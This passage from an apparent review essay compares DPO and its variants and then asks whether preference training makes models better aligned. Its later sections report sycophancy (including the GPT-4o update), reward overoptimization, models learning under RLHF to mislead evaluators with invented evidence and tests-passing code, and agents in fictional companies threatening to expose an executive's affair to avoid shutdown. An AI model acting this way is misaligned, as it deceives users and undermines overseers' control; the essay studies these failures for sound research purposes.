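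**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) changes the data. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced pairs with single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, like the thumbs up and down in a chat window. Let $\rho$ again be an answer's log-ratio, and $z_0$ an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. With equal weights on good and bad answers, the loss is

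$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{for a good answer,} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{for a bad one.}\end{cases}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 1$, a good answer with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of 0.475. If the policy moved away from the reference model in every respect, $z_0$ would rise along with $\rho$ and the loss would not fall.

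KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. KTO uses a reference point, but its default weights are equal, so it reflects the stronger reaction to losses only if developers adjust them. It also largely ignores examples with extreme log-ratios. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects the policy from mislabelled answers but may stop it from learning difficult ones.

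**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimization) merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model only on preferred answers and found that the rejected answers became more likely too. Supervised training teaches a model the general style of a conversation, which good and bad replies share. They therefore added a penalty to the supervised loss:

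$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised loss on the preferred answer, and $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If $p$ is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the other, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the penalty is 0.51 before weighting. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds only 0.05 to a supervised loss of 0.69. ORPO needs neither a reference model nor a separate supervised stage.

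**SimPO** (simple preference optimization) also removes the reference model, but keeps the form of the DPO loss. *SimPO* (2024) uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. With the same average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, the loss is 0.26. Without the division by length, a long answer would score lower just because it contains more tokens.

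*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains why SimPO drops the reference model. DPO rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, so the less likely of two answers can have the higher reward. SimPO's reward is based on the probabilities the model uses to generate text. Dropping the reference model also saves memory, but *SimPO* notes that DPO could save as much if developers computed the reference model's probabilities separately, which they usually don't.

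Whether any of these changes improves on DPO is a separate question, because a well-motivated formula can still make little difference in practice.

### A tree of descent

DPO builds on earlier RLHF work. Its theorem depends on RLHF's penalised objective, and its experiments used preference data that Stiennon and colleagues and Anthropic had collected. None of the six DPO researchers had worked on the five main RLHF papers, so this was not one team continuing its own project.

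DPO also draws on older work outside alignment research. Rafailov and colleagues credit its closed-form solution to earlier work in reinforcement learning, including a 2007 paper on controlling robots. Someone would probably have trained models directly on preferences even without the theorem, since SLiC-HF, another method from 2023, did so with a loss that requires a minimum margin between the two answers. The theorem's contribution was to connect such a loss to the goal that RLHF developers already had.

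Rafailov and colleagues do not use Constitutional AI to derive DPO. They cite it only as background, as an example of using models to generate preference data. Both methods developed from RLHF, but neither developed from the other, so preference training did not develop in a single line.

IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO each start from DPO's approach, and none requires the others. The ORPO paper cites KTO as related work, and the KTO paper uses ORPO as a baseline, but neither method contains any part of the other. Citations like these increase citation density but don't extend any sequence of methods that build on one another.

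The variants also differ in how much of DPO they keep. IPO keeps the KL penalty but changes what the policy maximises. KTO keeps the reference model but is no longer trained to predict preferences between pairs. ORPO and SimPO have no reference model, so the proof that DPO targets the same policy as RLHF doesn't cover them.

Hong et al. and Ethayarajh et al. both trained models on UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled. Their experiments combine a loss from the DPO branch with the use of a model as judge, which follows the same idea as constitutional AI.

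### DPO in current training

*WildTrace* describes DPO as part of the typical training recipe. *When Data is the Algorithm* calls it "widely adopted" but says that most leading developers don't disclose their preference pairs. The public evidence therefore comes mainly from open models.

That study trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on five public DPO datasets and tested them on 14 benchmarks. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, DPO on the best dataset raised the Llama model's average score from 50.1 to 54.0 and the Qwen model's from 56.6 to 59.6. The worst dataset hardly changed Llama's average. In four of the datasets, an independent reward model's scores matched only 70% to 80% of the preference labels. Some of the mismatches may be the reward model's errors, but wrong labels are a particular concern for DPO because its loss gives more weight to pairs that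 the policy ranks in the opposite order from the label.

DPO's main limitation in current recipes is the kind of signal it can use. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that DPO learns only from preferences, while policy-gradient methods such as PPO and the newer GRPO can use any reward. If a program passes its tests, a policy-gradient method can use that result directly, but DPO first needs someone to pair the program with a worse one. This makes DPO better suited to tone, helpfulness and other qualities that can't be checked automatically.

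Researchers are still adapting the method. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *FestDPO* (2026) extends DPO to generators that produce an output in a few steps. The derivation in *FestDPO* starts from the same penalised objective that Ziegler and colleagues used for text in 2019.

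## Whether the variants of direct preference optimization add anything new

Researchers claim that almost every new variant of DPO outperforms the original. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) points out that these claims are hard to compare because each paper uses its own base model, training data and tests. Some researchers have therefore compared the formulas to see whether the methods differ. Others have trained many variants under the same conditions and compared the resulting models.

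### Comparing the formulas

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents Opal, a procedure for deciding whether two preference losses are the same objective in different notation. It starts from the margin $m$, the score of the preferred answer $y_w$ minus the score of the rejected answer $y_l$. A method can change this margin in three ways. It can add a term for each answer, giving $m + \phi(y_w) - \phi(y_l)$, as DPO does to include the reference model. It can reweight the margin by multiplying it by a number. Or it can link the margin to a loss by applying a function, such as the logistic function in DPO.

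Opal merges all the additions into one, then all the reweightings, then all the links. This works only if each added term comes from a score that an answer has on its own, the weight depends only on the prompt, and the link always rises or always falls as the margin grows. Opal then shifts the scores so that they average zero, which leaves one canonical form. Methods with the same canonical form count as equivalent. If a method breaks one of these conditions, Opal produces a witness, a numerical example of the violation that anyone can check.

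Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) comes from game theory. Its derivation looks for a policy whose answers no rival policy can beat. After simplification, Gaikwad gives its margin as

$$\beta \log \pi(y_w) - \beta \log \pi(y_l) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l).$$

Grouping the terms by answer gives $\beta\rho(y_w) - \beta\rho(y_l)$, which is DPO's margin.

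GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, does not reduce in this way. It samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only two answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, the adjusted gap between them is 2.0. If the group also includes answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, the gap between the first two is about 0.9. In DPO, the margin between two answers does not depend on the other answers in the batch.

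Gaikwad applied Opal to 33 methods.

| Result | Number of methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same form as DPO | 10, counting DPO | SPPO, RSO |
| Same form as each other | 2 | SimPO, ORPO |
| Same form as each other | 2 | IPO, IPO-MD |
| A form of their own | 11 | CPO, SLiC-HF |
| No canonical form, with a witness | 5 | GRPO, KTO |
| Outside Opal's scope | 3 | PPO |

The first 25 methods share only 14 forms, four of which belong to ranking methods from 2005 to 2010. The paper counts the last three methods as irreducible, but only because they don't work with margins between whole answers. PPO, for example, weights each answer by its own advantage.

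A variant in the same class as DPO can still differ from it. RSO (rejection sampling optimization) changes how developers select the answers that go into the training pairs, which Opal doesn't capture because it covers only the loss. Gaikwad also cautions that equivalent losses can have gradients of different sizes, so training may end with different parameters.

The classes are not entirely consistent either. DPO and IPO score answers the same way and differ only in the function they apply to the margin, yet Opal separates them. It groups SimPO with ORPO, although SimPO scores answers by average log-probability per token and ORPO uses log-odds. If two answers have average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the margin before scaling is 0.22 for SimPO and 0.41 for ORPO. At 0.9 and 0.8, SimPO's margin falls to 0.12 and ORPO's rises to 0.81. The two methods always rank the answers in the same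 order, but they update the model with different strength.

Hong and colleagues chose odds because a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected answer's tokens too severely in a model that was still learning the task. ORPO also has a supervised loss on the preferred answer, which is not a margin. IPO's squared loss falls until the margin reaches its target and then rises, so it breaks the third condition, although Gaikwad lists it as meeting all three.

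The figure of 14 forms is therefore approximate. But other work supports the more general point that very different derivations can lead to nearly the same loss. Zhao and colleagues examined more than ten variants and found that they could describe most of them as combinations of seven components, including the shape of the loss, the treatment of length, and the choice of reference model.

### Twenty losses under the same conditions

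Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each of 20 losses, including DPO, using the same starting model, data and optimizer. Li ran each loss five times with different random seeds, which are meant to vary details such as the order of the training examples. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the score was the percentage of 1,319 test problems it answered correctly.

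| Loss | Average score | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two losses were equally good. Researchers often accept anything below 0.05, but with 19 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 62%. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, a standard correction, and accepted only p-values below 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

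This correction guards against false alarms, but it also makes real gains easy to miss. Given how much the reported scores varied between runs, a variant would have needed to beat DPO by about six points to pass, although Li states that five seeds were enough to detect a difference of one point. ORPO's four-point gain may well be real. The experiment gives good evidence against a large gain from any of these losses at this size, but little evidence against a gain of two or three points.

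ORPO's gain may also have little to do with preferences. In a separate comparison with three seeds, plain supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions scored 54.4%, slightly more than ORPO. ORPO includes supervised training on the preferred answer, and DPO-Positive, which came second, penalises the model for making that answer less likely. The gains on this task may therefore have come from imitating good answers. This explanation is tentative, because CPO (contrastive preference optimization) also has a supervised term and gained only 1.7 points.

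SimPO came last and ORPO came first, although Opal puts them in the same class. The supervised term could account for part of that gap, and SimPO's settings may account for more. Li reports using each method's published defaults, but ran SimPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, while *SimPO* recommends a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. SimPO reaches its target when the average log-probabilities of the two answers differ by $\gamma/\beta$. In Li's runs this target was 5, which would make a typical token in the preferred answer about 148 times as likely as one in the rejected answer. With the recommended settings, it would be between 1.2 and 2.1 times as likely.

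SPPO raises a similar doubt about whether the code matches the formulas. Its loss climbed to 84 in Li's runs. DPO's loss could reach that value only if the policy favoured the rejected answers by an enormous margin, so Li was probably not training with the formula that Gaikwad simplified to DPO.

A bug also made the software that ordered the training data ignore the random seed, so runs that should have differed were identical. Li found the error afterwards, corrected it and retrained five methods, including supervised fine-tuning, at 1.5 billion parameters. Their order stayed the same, but DPO's score fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. In the comparison of 20 losses, Li writes that 12 of them finished all five runs with exactly the same training loss, but also reports scores that varied between runs for every one of them. Li doesn't explain how both can be true, which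 makes the p-values harder to trust.

### Larger models and other tasks

The order changed when Li moved to a model with 7 billion parameters. SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO with 83.9%, IPO with 81.4% and KTO with 80.2%. SimPO's unusual settings therefore can't fully explain its poor result on the smaller model. However, an answer counted as correct only if it appeared in the expected format. With a more flexible way of finding the answer, DPO scored 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%. The corrected runs covered only smaller models, so each score at 7 billion parameters effectively comes from a single run.

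The format of an answer can matter more than the mathematics in such a test. Before this training, the model with 3 billion parameters scored 62.9% under flexible marking and 10.7% under strict marking. Five methods differed by 19 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.54 points on a harder set of mathematics problems. These tests measure how well a loss teaches a model to solve and present mathematics problems. They don't measure honesty, harmlessness or whether a model respects a user's intentions, so two losses that tie on them could still differ on alignment.

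Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, used tasks closer to the original purpose of preference training. They compared 17 algorithms on summarising Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in more than 3,500 training runs. To give every method a similar chance to do well, they tested each with three values of three settings, which they chose after talking to the methods' developers.

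A judge model with 7 billion parameters then compared each trained model's answers with those of the supervised model it had started from. DPO won 69% of comparisons on both tasks. IPO matched it on summaries but won only 51% on dialogue. KTO won 57% and 59%, and SLiC, a method from the same year as DPO, won 48% and 52%. None of the other direct preference methods beat DPO on either task. GRPO did better on summaries, with 75%. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, matched DPO on both tasks once the researchers subtracted a baseline from its rewards.

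These percentages are rough. Each comes from 200 prompts, so chance could move a figure of 69% by about six points in either direction. The judge was also right only 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a model that truly won 80% of comparisons would appear to win 62%. The trained model was small, with just 2 billion parameters. Spangher and colleagues also used an online form of DPO that collects new preferences during training, so their result doesn't directly show how the version that learns from fixed pairs would rank.

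A smaller comparison on a very different task had a similar result. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, trained models to write Amazon reviews in the style of particular customers, and measured how many words each review shared with the one the customer had written. On film and television reviews, DPO scored 0.355, KTO 0.352, ORPO 0.345, CPO 0.320 and IPO 0.252. KTO was slightly ahead on another measure of overlap. The test was preliminary, with no repeated runs or error bars, so only IPO's deficit is large enough to take seriously.

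Developers can also improve results without changing the loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* combined selected examples from five datasets into one that was 30% smaller than the best of the five. Training on it with the same DPO loss gave better results on key benchmarks. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) selected prompts whose possible answers differ sharply in quality. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" gets nearly the same answer every time, so it teaches the model little, while a request for help with hacking can produce anything from compliance to refusal. Training on the 10% of prompts with the greatest variation worked better than training on the full dataset.

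### How a leaderboard can reward length

Many papers found improvements even though the variants are so similar, and part of the reason may be how they tested chat models. AlpacaEval 2, one of the most popular tests, has 805 questions. For each question, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with an answer that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, and the model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins.

Judges of this kind tend to favour long answers. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a model's answers. DPO can also make models wordy, and their answers are sometimes much longer than either answer in the training pairs. A new loss that happens to lengthen answers slightly more would therefore move up the leaderboard even if the answers were no better. Its developers could report the gain in good faith,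 and the next team would have a higher score to beat.

AlpacaEval 2 now also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for wordiness. *SimPO* gives both the raw and length-controlled win rates for methods trained on the same Mistral model.

| Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| CPO | 28.8% | 23.8% |
| SimPO | 34.8% | 32.1% |

CPO scores almost four points higher than DPO on the raw figures, but three points lower after the correction for length. SimPO's lead over DPO shrinks from 9.9 points to 5.3, so length can't explain all of it. After SimPO training, a version of Google's Gemma 2 also rose from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. This is evidence that SimPO made the model more popular than the original Gemma, but the comparison doesn't include a DPO version.

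Uneven tuning can also favor a new method, since a team that spends weeks tuning its own method and an afternoon on the baselines will usually find that its own method wins. *SimPO* acknowledges that tuning is crucial for all of these methods, including DPO. When Zhao and colleagues tuned DPO and IPO separately, DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, even though IPO makes weaker assumptions about people's preferences.

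### What a variant can offer besides a higher score

A new loss can be useful without producing a better model, for example by reducing the memory or time needed for training. SimPO and ORPO save memory by dropping the reference model, although the time saved can be modest. In Li's runs on one processor, SimPO took about 14 minutes and DPO took 20 at 1.5 billion parameters, while at 7 billion SimPO took about 330 minutes and DPO took 360. ORPO also removes the need for a separate supervised stage, a saving that final scores don't measure.

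KTO has a stronger defence, because it works with data that DPO can't use. A company may have millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but few pairs of answers to the same prompt. Tests that give every method paired data ignore this advantage. KTO's near tie with DPO in Li's smaller experiment can therefore be seen as a point in its favour, since developers could use cheaper labels and perhaps lose little performance. Its larger deficits at 7 billion parameters and in the comparison by Spangher and colleagues suggest that the loss in performance may sometimes be greater.

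IPO mainly contributed an explanation of why DPO fails on one-sided data. That explanation remains true even though IPO has done worse than DPO in several later tests, and a developer can apply it while keeping DPO's original loss. The work on DPO-Positive likewise drew attention to preferred answers becoming less likely during training, which anyone using DPO can monitor.

### Many papers and fewer results

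The variants of DPO differ greatly in how much they add to knowledge, which a count of papers would hide. The contributions that matter in a mature field are results that later researchers can rely on without having to establish them again. Examples include the explanation of DPO's failure on one-sided data and the discovery that single ratings can replace pairs, at least on some tasks. A formula that beats DPO by two points on one leaderboard, but loses that lead when someone else tunes both methods, is not a lasting result.

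Citation density does not show how a paper uses the work it cites. If 20 papers each proposed a loss and cited all their predecessors, they would contain 190 links and have the maximum density of 1, even if each paper used the earlier ones only as rows in a table of scores. Jin and colleagues cite the variants they tested, report that none consistently beat DPO, and use DPO for the rest of their work. For CPO, they cite a 2017 paper on constrained policy optimization, an unrelated method with the same initials, and that link would still count towards the density of the literature.

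Li draws a parallel with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Researchers published hundreds of papers on improved GANs. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Mario Lucic and colleagues compared a number of versions under controlled conditions and found that most did not significantly outperform the original. GANs were not an alignment method, so a large family of similar losses doesn't need an explanation specific to alignment research. Such a family can arise wherever a popular method has a formula that is easy to modify and a score that is easy to report.

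The comparisons are themselves a kind of accumulation, because they depend on the earlier variants. Zhao and colleagues went further, judging four of the seven components useful and combining three in a new loss. It averages over an answer's length, as SimPO does, and blends two kinds of reference model. With this loss and some further tuning, they raised the length-controlled win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 22.9% to 51.7%. Removing any of the components lowered the score. The evidence still comes from a single leaderboard with an AI judge, but the paper extends earlier work in the full sense, since its method consists largely of parts that others introduced.

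The same analysis also found some duplication. Averaging over length is one of SimPO's central ideas, but RRHF had used it in 2023, and ORPO's loss contains it too. *SimPO* cites both methods, prints both formulas, and notes the similarity to RRHF. But according to Zhao and colleagues, the connection between SimPO and ORPO had gone unnoticed in the literature, even though *SimPO* used ORPO as a baseline.

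## Whether preference training makes models better aligned

Premise 3 of the argument from citations is that preference training is alignment research. Supporting it requires evidence that this training makes models better aligned than greater ability alone would. The safety aims of RLHF's developers are not enough, because a method can fail to do what its developers intended.

### Progress beyond general ability

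A more capable model often looks safer because it makes fewer mistakes. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) therefore look for differential progress, meaning technical improvements that raise a model's safety more than its other qualities. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety.

Let $S(c)$ be the safety score that models of ability $c$ usually reach. If a method moves a model from ability $c_0$ and safety $s_0$ to ability $c_1$ and safety $s_1$, the differential part of the gain is

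$$(s_1 - s_0) - \big(S(c_1) - S(c_0)\big).$$

Suppose safety scores usually rise by two points for each point of ability. A method that adds 3 points of ability and 10 of safety has a differential gain of 4, because a 3-point rise in ability usually comes with a 6-point rise in safety. If the method had added 10 points of ability instead, the differential gain would be −10, even though the safety score still rose by 10.

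By this measure, InstructGPT made differential progress at following instructions, since labellers preferred it even though its training had lowered some benchmark scores. But a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better. The helpful-only assistant, for example, gave advice on hacking a neighbour's wifi. Training a model to follow instructions better gives users more control over it, and whether that makes anyone safer depends on the users.

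Refusing dangerous requests is easier to classify as alignment, because ability alone doesn't make a model decline to help with a crime and can make its help more dangerous. It is difficult to test, because the test must also include legitimate requests. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

A model that learns to please its raters can become less aligned. If the reward model scores agreeing with users higher than correcting them, the policy will learn to agree with users even when they are wrong. Its ratings will then rise even though it is no more capable and less honest.

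### Safety scores that track ability

Ren and colleagues examined how far common safety benchmarks measure anything other than ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across the models. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Each model's position along this component is its capabilities score. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

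Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. For $n$ models without ties, this is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two and the bottom two have swapped places, the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. Higher always means safer in these results, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

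| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | A judge model likes its answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers in anonymous votes | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
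| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the two alignment benchmarks that measure what preference training aims for, which is answers that people prefer. Ren and colleagues concluded that both largely measure ability and the computing power spent on training. The ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench.

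However, 67.5% is a lenient standard because it comes from comparing pairs of single benchmarks, while the alignment scores were compared with a composite of 12, which is less noisy. A component that explains 70.8% of the variation must correlate with a typical benchmark in the set at about 84%, the square root of 0.708. MT-Bench is close to that, but Chatbot Arena is well below it. With only 26 models, sampling error alone could put the Arena figure anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The conclusion is therefore secure for MT-Bench but less certain for Chatbot Arena's user votes.

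A correlation across models also can't show whether a training method works. Suppose three models have ability scores of 1, 2 and 3 and safety scores of 10, 20 and 30, and a new method adds 15 points to each safety score. The correlation is 100% before and after, even though the method made every model much safer relative to its ability. Ren and colleagues give the Brier score as a real example. It measures how well a model's confidence fits its results, and it correlates with accuracy at 95.5% across chat models, but it may still isolate the effect of a technique when researchers test the technique on a single model. Ren and colleagues doubt researchers will stick to such careful comparisons once a score becomes popular, because it is easier to raise the score with a bigger model.

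Some of their results concern the change from base model to chat model. Calibration got worse, with one measure of error rising by 11.5% on average. Sycophancy increased with ability about as strongly among base models (−65.6%) as among chat models, so preference training can't be its only source. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the percentages may differ for newer ones.

### Comparing a model with itself

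Measuring the same model before and after preference training avoids most of these problems. The early evidence of this kind favours preference training, but it dates from 2022 and 2023. Examples include labellers' preference for InstructGPT and the harmlessness ratings that Lee and colleagues collected.

A much stricter test is recent. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work in 2026 on ten known faults, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods for open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method had about 30 minutes on one processor. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault, and a method's result on each was the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

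$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they couldn't succeed by improving only one. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and kept one safety benchmark hidden from the agents.

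For all ten faults, the model retrained with the agents' leading method did better than the original on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke each fault, the retrained models did better in almost every case. This is differential progress in nearly the sense defined above, because the model is the same and its ability could not have risen enough to explain the results.

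Preference training accounts for some of the improvement. For power seeking, 95% of the methods the agents proposed used it, mostly as DPO. For jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference methods when these worked better. But for sycophancy, 98% of the methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers. Sycophancy was also hard to reduce, and in two of the runs Chen and colleagues report, the agents closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

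The improvements came with lower scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a word limit. Scores fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check missed these losses because its samples were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues count IFEval as a measure of capability, while Ouyang and colleagues treated following instructions as the core of alignment. By that older definition, the agents improved one kind of alignment partly by weakening another.

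The same team also tried a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. About 2,400 examples raised the model's score on an automated audit of all ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Llama 2-Chat, by contrast, needed more than 1.4 million human comparisons. The agent was optimising for the audit itself, so the 65% may overstate the improvement, but the result suggests that the quality of preference data matters more than the amount.

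### When the reward stops tracking quality

Part of the evidence against premise 3 concerns what happens when training optimises too hard for an imperfect reward. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive for thousands of measurements, so they replaced the human judge with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, optimised policies against those smaller models, and scored the results with the gold standard.

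The score from the small reward model kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the peak is at $d = 10.3$, a divergence of about 106, with a score of 3.1. By a divergence of 400 the score has fallen to 2.0, and by about 790 the policy is no better than when it started. Larger reward models and more data moved the peak further out. The KL penalty didn't improve the best gold score in these experiments, and worked much like stopping early.

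Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov, Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, and found the same rise and fall in quality. Quality often started to decline before the model had seen all the training pairs once. This is likely because further training moves more probability to answers that nobody has judged.

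Over-optimisation is more a fault in how developers use preference training than an argument that it can't work. A developer who keeps measuring real quality can stop optimising near its peak. But the measurement has to be more accurate than the reward model, and in Gao's experiment it was by construction. Developers of a real assistant have human raters, whose errors may be the same ones that the reward model learned.

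### Models that learn to please

Sycophancy is an example of such a shared error. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five adjusted their answers to suit the user, for instance by giving warmer feedback on a text the user claimed to like.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether preference data encourages models to agree with users. It used a language model to record how the two answers differed in each of about 15,000 of Anthropic's published comparisons, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the human judge had chosen. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. The paper also tested Claude 2's reward model on questions from users who held a common misconception. The reward model scored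 an answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake helpfully, the answer that agreed still scored higher almost half the time for the hardest misconceptions.

Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, which fits the trend Ren and colleagues found among base models. Sycophancy begins in earlier stages of training, and preference training can strengthen it because people like agreement.

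OpenAI repeated the mistake at full scale in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automatic tests, and users in a trial liked it. A few expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update without a sycophancy test among those it used to decide on releases.

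This was a clear loss for differential progress, although the usual measurements showed a gain. The damage was limited because users could see the flattery, complained within days, and got the old model back.

Alignment researchers are more worried by a result about errors that raters can't see. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to resemble a busy person's judgement. They then gave recruited evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was right, and compared those decisions with the correct ones.

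After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained models to deceive, but these models learned to persuade evaluators under an ordinary reward, without being asked to.

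The evaluators had little time, and the reward for programs came from a couple of easy tests, so more careful labelling would probably have reduced the effect. That defence is weaker for harder work, because while ten minutes is a short time to check a page of code, even a month might be short for checking the output of an AI system that writes most of a company's software.

### From conversation to action

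Since 2025, the main question has been whether alignment training on conversations carries over to agents, which are models that use tools and act on their own. That year, Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them a goal and a chance to reach it unethically. In one scenario, an agent reading company email learns that an executive intends to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair.

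Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behavior. The harmlessness training might have encouraged it, some other part of training might have generalized to it, or the harmlessness training might not have extended to it. They concluded that the last was largely responsible. Almost all of the harmlessness training for Claude 4 had been ordinary RLHF on conversations without tools. This was enough for chat, but in the new setting the model seemed to fall back on its pretraining, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. In one scenario, the AI misbehaved more often when it had a name other than Claude.

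They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training, mostly supervised fine-tuning, and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
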